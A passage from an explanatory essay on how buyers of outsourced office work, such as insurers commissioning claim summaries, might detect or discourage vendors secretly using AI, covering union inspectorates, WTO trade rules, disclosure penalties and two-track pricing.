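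The unions first used the arbitration clause against two brands they accused of doing too little to get factories repaired. A tribunal in The Hague allowed both cases to proceed, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh Accord’s binding arbitration process scores legal win*. Both brands then settled, one for $2.3 million, most of which went to repairs. No brand had faced a bill like that under a voluntary code, but two cases in more than a decade are too few to show how often the threat of arbitration works.

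The main criticism is that repairs are slow. Thirteen years after the collapse, more than 29,000 hazards still had no verified repair. The International Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire* acknowledges that hundreds of factories have yet to finish their repairs. The agreement also depends on brands continuing to sign. Some have left, factory owners have challenged it in court, and the current terms for Bangladesh run only until 31 December 2026.

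Buyers of office work could set up a similar inspectorate with the clerks' unions. It could work in any country, since the buyers' contracts would give it access. Like an auditor shared by several buyers, it could catch a vendor that sold the same hours twice. Complaints from clerks could partly replace the missing physical evidence. Arbitration would make it expensive for the insurer to ignore the inspectors' findings.

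But workers would have more mixed motives than in Bangladesh. A fire exit protects everyone in the building, while a clerk who uses a chatbot at home gains from keeping quiet, and many vendors' offices may have no union to complain to. Inspectors would also have a harder job, because a chatbot is easier to hide than a blocked exit.

The agreement could cover prices too. For much of the twentieth century, American garment unions had "jobbers agreements" with the companies that ordered sewing from contractors. These companies had to pay the contractor a fair price and were directly liable for some of the labour costs. A fair price would help an honest vendor keep its clerks, but without inspections it would only increase a dishonest vendor's profit from secretly using AI.

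Getting buyers to sign may be the hardest part. The brands joined after the deaths at Rana Plaza, and a scandal over unread claim files is unlikely to put as much pressure on insurers. Few enforceable agreements of this kind exist even for physical goods, according to LSE's *Enforceable brand agreements the solution to the problem* (2024).

### Do trade rules let a country restrict a service by its production method?

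A law that barred foreign services because AI produced them might conflict with the General Agreement on Trade in Services, which binds members of the World Trade Organization. The agreement's duties on market access and equal treatment apply only in sectors that a country has agreed to open, and they don't cover services that governments buy for their own use. In an open sector, a country must treat foreign services no less favourably than "like" domestic ones.

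Whether an AI summary is "like" a human one is debatable. Lawyers have argued for decades over whether a country may treat identical goods differently because of how they were made. In *The Product/Process Distinction* (2000), the legal scholars Robert Howse and Donald Regan argued that the treaty on goods contains no general rule against this, as long as the law doesn't favour domestic producers. In a 2016 dispute between Panama and Argentina, the WTO's Appellate Body held that the likeness of services depends on whether they compete. AI and human summaries compete, so they could well count as "like".

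That matters only if the law treats foreign vendors worse. A human-labour requirement that applied to everyone would probably be safe, and might even favour offshore vendors, whose staff cost much less. Enforcement measures are more open to challenge. Foreign vendors could complain about a presumption of AI use that applied only to work from abroad, or about a duty to keep all their logs on American servers.

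The United States lost a case on similar grounds in 2005, after Antigua challenged the US ban on online betting. The Appellate Body held that the ban amounted to a quota of zero in a sector the United States had opened. It accepted that such a ban could be necessary to protect public morals, but the United States had not shown that it applied the ban equally to American companies that took remote bets on horse races. A country that banned AI therapy from abroad could defend the ban on health grounds, but not if it let its own companies offer it. The agreement also has an exception for measures that prevent "deceptive and fraudulent practices", which suits disclosure rules well because secretly selling AI work as human is deceptive.

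The practical risk from the WTO is smaller than it was in 2005. The Appellate Body stopped working in December 2019, and since then a country that loses at the first stage has often been able to block the ruling by appealing to a body that can't hear the case.

In 2006 Congress took another approach to foreign betting sites, requiring banks and card companies to block payments for illegal online gambling. An insurer's or intermediary's payments to a vendor abroad also pass through banks, so payment is the closest equivalent to a customs check on outsourced office work. But while a bank can often recognise a betting site from its name and line of business, it can't tell from a payment for claim summaries whether clerks or a chatbot wrote them.

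## Would it be better to regulate the result than the method?

Enforcing a rule about how a vendor works requires finding out how it worked, and a vendor abroad can often prevent that. If the law regulated the result instead, the buyer would set a quality standard and be liable for errors, and the vendor could use any tools it liked. This would suit the insurer's claim summaries fairly well, but not surveys or therapy, where the customer is paying for a person. It would also do nothing to protect jobs.

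### The case for judging only the work

Analysts who cover customer service made part of this case against the US Senate's call-centre bill in *The Proposed US Bill to Mandate Human Customer Support* (Mitchell, 2025). Liz Miller of Constellation Research received four calls from an apparently local Los Angeles number, which she traced through Kansas to the Philippines. She thinks the company could still have claimed to be in America. Mitchell expects such callers to ignore the law and expects it to worry mostly well-meaning companies. Justin Robbins of Metric Sherpa said customers want transparency, trust and a fast solution. Zeus Kerravala of ZK Research would leave the matter to the market because, he says, customer demand made some online banks bring back live agents.

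The bill's sponsor, Senator Gallego, takes a similar position. He told CBS News that a good experience with an AI bot is no problem if the caller knows it is a bot.

Some evidence suggests that buyers don't notice or mind when AI replaces human work. *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared simple computer games designed by people using an AI coding agent with games an AI designed on its own. Participants were willing to pay 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when they didn't know who had designed them and 6.0 cents more when they did. The gap between those two premiums could easily be chance. When asked to guess, participants gave the AI's games a 59% chance of being human-designed and the human ones 58%. But an AI had written the code for every game, so nobody could choose a fully human product, and findings about a minute's entertainment may not apply to work such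 as medical summaries.

Unlike a bank's customer, who can change banks, a patient can't choose who summarises a claim file, so a result rule for insurers would need liability as well as competition. Suppose the insurer charges the vendor $100 for every serious error, and AI makes one in 2% of the month's 10,000 summaries. Unchecked AI costs the vendor $2,000 to run and $20,000 in charges. If the vendor pays $1 a summary for a human edit that catches four-fifths of the errors, it spends $10,000 on editing but cuts the charges to $4,000, saving $6,000 overall. If a better model cuts the error rate to 0.1%, charges for unchecked work fall to $1,000 and editing costs more than it saves. The vendor therefore has a reason to keep human editors for as long as they reduce the charges by more than they cost, and the insurer doesn't need to know whether a person or AI did the work.

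The insurer has to find the errors. It could check 500 summaries a month against its own copies of the files and charge $2,000 for each error, which comes to the same amount on average. At 25 minutes a file, this takes about 208 hours a month and costs roughly $5,000 at the American customer service salary the FCC cites. The insurer can do all of this in its own offices, without the vendor's cooperation. But a sample of 500 would usually miss an error that occurs once in a thousand summaries, however much harm it does, and the insurer can't collect more than the vendor can pay.

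### When the customer is paying for a person

A quality test needs a right answer that doesn't depend on who gives it. A pollster who asks nurses whether they plan to quit has no such answer to check responses against. If 20% of nurses plan to quit, but a chatbot writes 30% of the responses and says yes half the time, the pollster will report 29%. Each false response looks fine on its own. This is one reason many researchers forbid crowd workers to use chatbots.

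Companies that buy human-written text to train AI have a similar problem. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output lose the rarer patterns in the original data. That can happen even if no single text contains a mistake. The problem also arises in peer review. A conference could cheaply get a chatbot's opinion of a paper itself, but it asks several experts because it wants separate judgements, which it doesn't get if they all consult the same model.

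Therapy is harder to classify because patients' recovery is measurable. But Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, cite research in which AI-written messages made people feel heard, though less so once they learned that a machine had written them. If part of the benefit depends on believing that a person is listening, a vendor could score well on a quality test because it hid its use of AI.

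Writers' organisations make a similar argument about books. The Authors Guild's "Human Authored" mark is based on the assumption that readers care who wrote a book as well as how good it is. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) supports this with 16 experiments, in which 27,491 participants rated creative writing lower if they believed that AI had written it or helped. But readers may not spend less on such writing. Martin Abel of Bowdoin College gave 654 people part of a short story labelled as human or AI work. The AI label lowered their ratings, but not the money or effort they would give to finish reading, even among the 36% who said they valued human writing more. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people tend to attribute art they like to human artists, whether or not a human made it, so hidden AI work may benefit from the reputation of human work.

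Regulating service quality would not address unions' concerns about jobs and working conditions. Dan Mauer of the CWA said in a statement that companies are using AI "to de-skill and speed up work and displace jobs". An AI agent that handled every call perfectly would pass any quality test but still displace the people who used to answer them. The CWA also blames offshoring on weak labour standards abroad, which such a test wouldn't measure either.

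If the aim is to protect jobs, requiring a set number of them may work better than restricting AI. An insurer could require the vendor to employ 42 clerks at a set wage and let them use any tools. An auditor can check this from payroll and interviews far more easily than they can detect chatbot use, though the vendor might still assign the same clerks to another customer.

### What it costs to admit using AI

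Disclosure rules work better if honest vendors don't suffer for complying. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. Participants had less trust in people who disclosed using AI. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* gives examples of drops between 16% and 20%. Trust could fall even further when someone else exposed undisclosed AI use. Disclosure is therefore safer when exposure is likely, but a vendor whose summaries pass for human work may reasonably expect not to be caught.

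Disclosure can also reduce pay. In *The AI Penalty* (2026), Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues found across 13 studies with 4,956 participants that people paid less to workers who had used AI, both in hypothetical cases and when paying gig workers real money. In an example from an earlier version of the paper, *The AI Penalization Effect* (2025), participants offered a designer $47 for work done without AI and $33 for work done with it. The penalty was smaller when an employment contract ruled out pay cuts.

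The largest effect was on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, which in August 2023 began requiring creators to say how they used AI. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, compared AI projects with others before and after the change, and estimated that the rule cut AI projects' funding by 39.8% and their number of backers by 23.9%. Detailed and credible disclosures reduced the loss, while very upbeat ones increased it. If the public was turning against AI projects at the time for other reasons, some of the fall may not be due to the rule.

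The penalty isn't universal. Abel's readers and the buyers of computer games paid as much for work labelled as AI as for work without that label, and *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that only some kinds of disclosure reduce trust in news articles. Workplace culture seems to matter too. In Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, 961 American office workers judged the same email, and those told that AI had helped were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend its author for a prominent project. But the stigma of laziness almost disappeared among people whose companies celebrate AI use. Atlassian sells workplace software, so it has a commercial interest in this finding.

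In nearly all of these experiments, people judge other individuals. A company that buys 10,000 summaries a month probably cares less about whether the vendor seems lazy and would respond to a disclosure by asking for a lower price, which still gives the vendor a reason to hide its AI use. Schilke and Reimann warn in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* that a penalty for disclosure can encourage concealment and fall mainly on those who comply.

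Freelancers describe much the same reasoning. In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) showed 100 freelancers AI policies written by real clients and asked what they would do. The answers were stated intentions, not observed behavior. Freelancers were more willing to disclose AI use under policies that encouraged it. Under a ban, they often saw reason to stay silent, because disclosure would confirm that they had broken the rule. Most said they would follow a clear policy, but without one, some treated low pay and short deadlines as permission. One said that a client who wanted 500 spreadsheet tasks by the following Wednesday was giving "a clear green light for AI". An insurer that offers $3 for a summary that takes a person 40 minutes may give the same impression.

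### Sharing the saving

A buyer could instead make disclosure profitable for the vendor. Morgan Lewis' *AI Changes the Terms* reports that companies negotiating outsourcing deals are reconsidering prices based on headcount, and lists shared savings and payment by outcome among the alternatives. It gives no numerical examples, so the figures below are invented.

In the running example, AI saves the vendor $3.80 a summary. If the vendor discloses its AI use and splits the saving equally with the insurer, the price falls from $5 to $3.10. The vendor then makes $29,000 a month, compared with $10,000 if people do the work and $48,000 if it uses AI in secret. The last column of the table gives the penalty needed to deter secret AI use if a yearly audit has a 30% chance of catching it.

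| Vendor's share of the saving | Price per summary | Monthly profit if it discloses | Extra monthly profit from hiding | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.20 | $10,000 | $38,000 | $1.52 million |
| 25% | $2.15 | $19,500 | $28,500 | $1.14 million |
| 50% | $3.10 | $29,000 | $19,000 | $760,000 |
| 75% | $4.05 | $38,500 | $9,500 | $380,000 |

Splitting the saving equally halves the vendor's motive to hide its AI use, and it saves the insurer $19,000 a month, some of which could pay for audits. But the motive disappears only if the vendor keeps the whole saving. The vendor could also admit to using AI for a third of the summaries and hide the rest of its AI use.

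The split may not last either. Once the insurer knows a summary costs 20 cents to produce, it can invite new bids, and a rival may offer to do the work for $1. A vendor that expects this will want a long contract that fixes its share before it discloses anything. The finding that contracts can protect AI users from pay cuts gives this some support, although it concerns employees rather than firms.

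Payment by outcome goes further. If the insurer pays $3.10 for an accurate summary whether a person or an AI writes it, the vendor gains nothing immediately by lying about its method. It might still conceal its use of AI to protect its price at the next renewal. Neither arrangement helps if the law requires a person to do the work, because the insurer can't lawfully share the proceeds of breaking that rule.

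### Two tracks with two prices

A buyer could also divide the work into an AI-free track and an AI-allowed track, with a price for each. There seems to be no published evidence on how this affects cheating by outsourcing vendors. Suppose the insurer sends 9,000 routine files a month to the AI-allowed track at 50 cents each and 1,000 complicated ones to the AI-free track at $5 each. Secretly using AI on the AI-free track still gains the vendor $3.80 a summary, but only on 1,000 summaries, so the most it could gain by cheating falls from $38,000 a month to $3,800. The insurer's monthly bill falls from $50,000 to $9,500. It could spend another $5 on checking each AI-free summary, for instance through a remote desktop, and still pay less than a third of its original bill.

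Having two tracks reduces the temptation to cheat because less work is restricted, but a vendor still earns as much from each lie. It would earn more if human work became a luxury and its price rose. Organic food has this problem. In 2019 a federal judge sentenced Randy Constant, a Missouri farmer, to more than ten years in prison over a scheme that sold about $142 million of grain, most of it falsely labelled as organic. Offering a choice doesn't guarantee honesty either. The 506 ICML reviewers broke an AI-free policy they had agreed to.

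The contract also has to define the tracks precisely. Some clients in Hwang and colleagues' survey had "no AI" policies that still allowed AI for drafts or administrative tasks. Freelancers generally considered using AI to draft an email minor, while clients considered it major if the email went to a customer.

Two tracks seem better for most buyers, with payment by outcome on the track that allows AI. The insurer could then focus its checks on work where it has a good reason to want a person. This might not satisfy a union, because nine-tenths of the summaries in the example would no longer need a clerk.

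### Side effects of strict rules

Strict rules could encourage buyers to automate openly. The National Retail Federation, whose members rely on call centres, told the FCC that its onshoring proposal could reduce American jobs by speeding up automation, according to Contact Center Pipeline's *FCC NPRMs Target Near/Offshore Call Centers*. An adviser quoted in CX Network's *FCC votes to make call centers great again* suggests that companies check whether their chatbots and phone menus are good enough before the rule takes effect. The first is an opponent's prediction and the second is business advice, so neither shows that rules have had this effect. Indirect evidence comes from a 2018 study by Grace Lordan and David Neumark, which found that increases in American minimum wages reduced the share of automatable jobs held by low-skilled workers. A rule that makes human work more expensive could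 plausibly do the same.

A buyer could also bring the work in-house, where it can supervise its staff. At the American salary cited earlier, 40 minutes of a clerk's time costs about $16, more than three times the vendor's price. If the only restriction is in the insurer's contract with the vendor, the insurer can drop the vendor and use AI itself for 20 cents. But if the law requires a person to read the files, that requirement can still apply in-house, and the insurer then has to pay its own staff or keep looking for a vendor it trusts.

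Either way, clerks abroad may lose their jobs. The Philippines has 16 to 18% of the world's jobs in outsourced business and IT services, according to AMRO, a regional economic monitoring office. A columnist in The Philippine Star (2026) argued that losing grants and loans under the Senate bill would generally not outweigh the savings from cheap labour. Philippine labour groups are more worried. CTUHR's *US call center bill a threat to Pinoy BPO employees* (2025) says both the bill and AI threaten the sector's reported 1.9 million workers, and that employers must not use either as an excuse for unjust dismissals.

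Honest vendors might also lose contracts on suspicion alone. There seem to be no figures on how often this happens. The freelancers Hwang and colleagues interviewed believed a client could end a contract or demand a refund over AI use, and most said they would simply accept it. None reported a conflict with a client. Before ending a contract, the insurer could show the vendor its evidence, allow a few weeks for a reply and keep paying for accurate work in the meantime.

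Dropping the restrictions would remove the danger of false accusations, but the vendor could then lawfully replace most of its 42 clerks with a chatbot, so the change would not necessarily be kinder to them.
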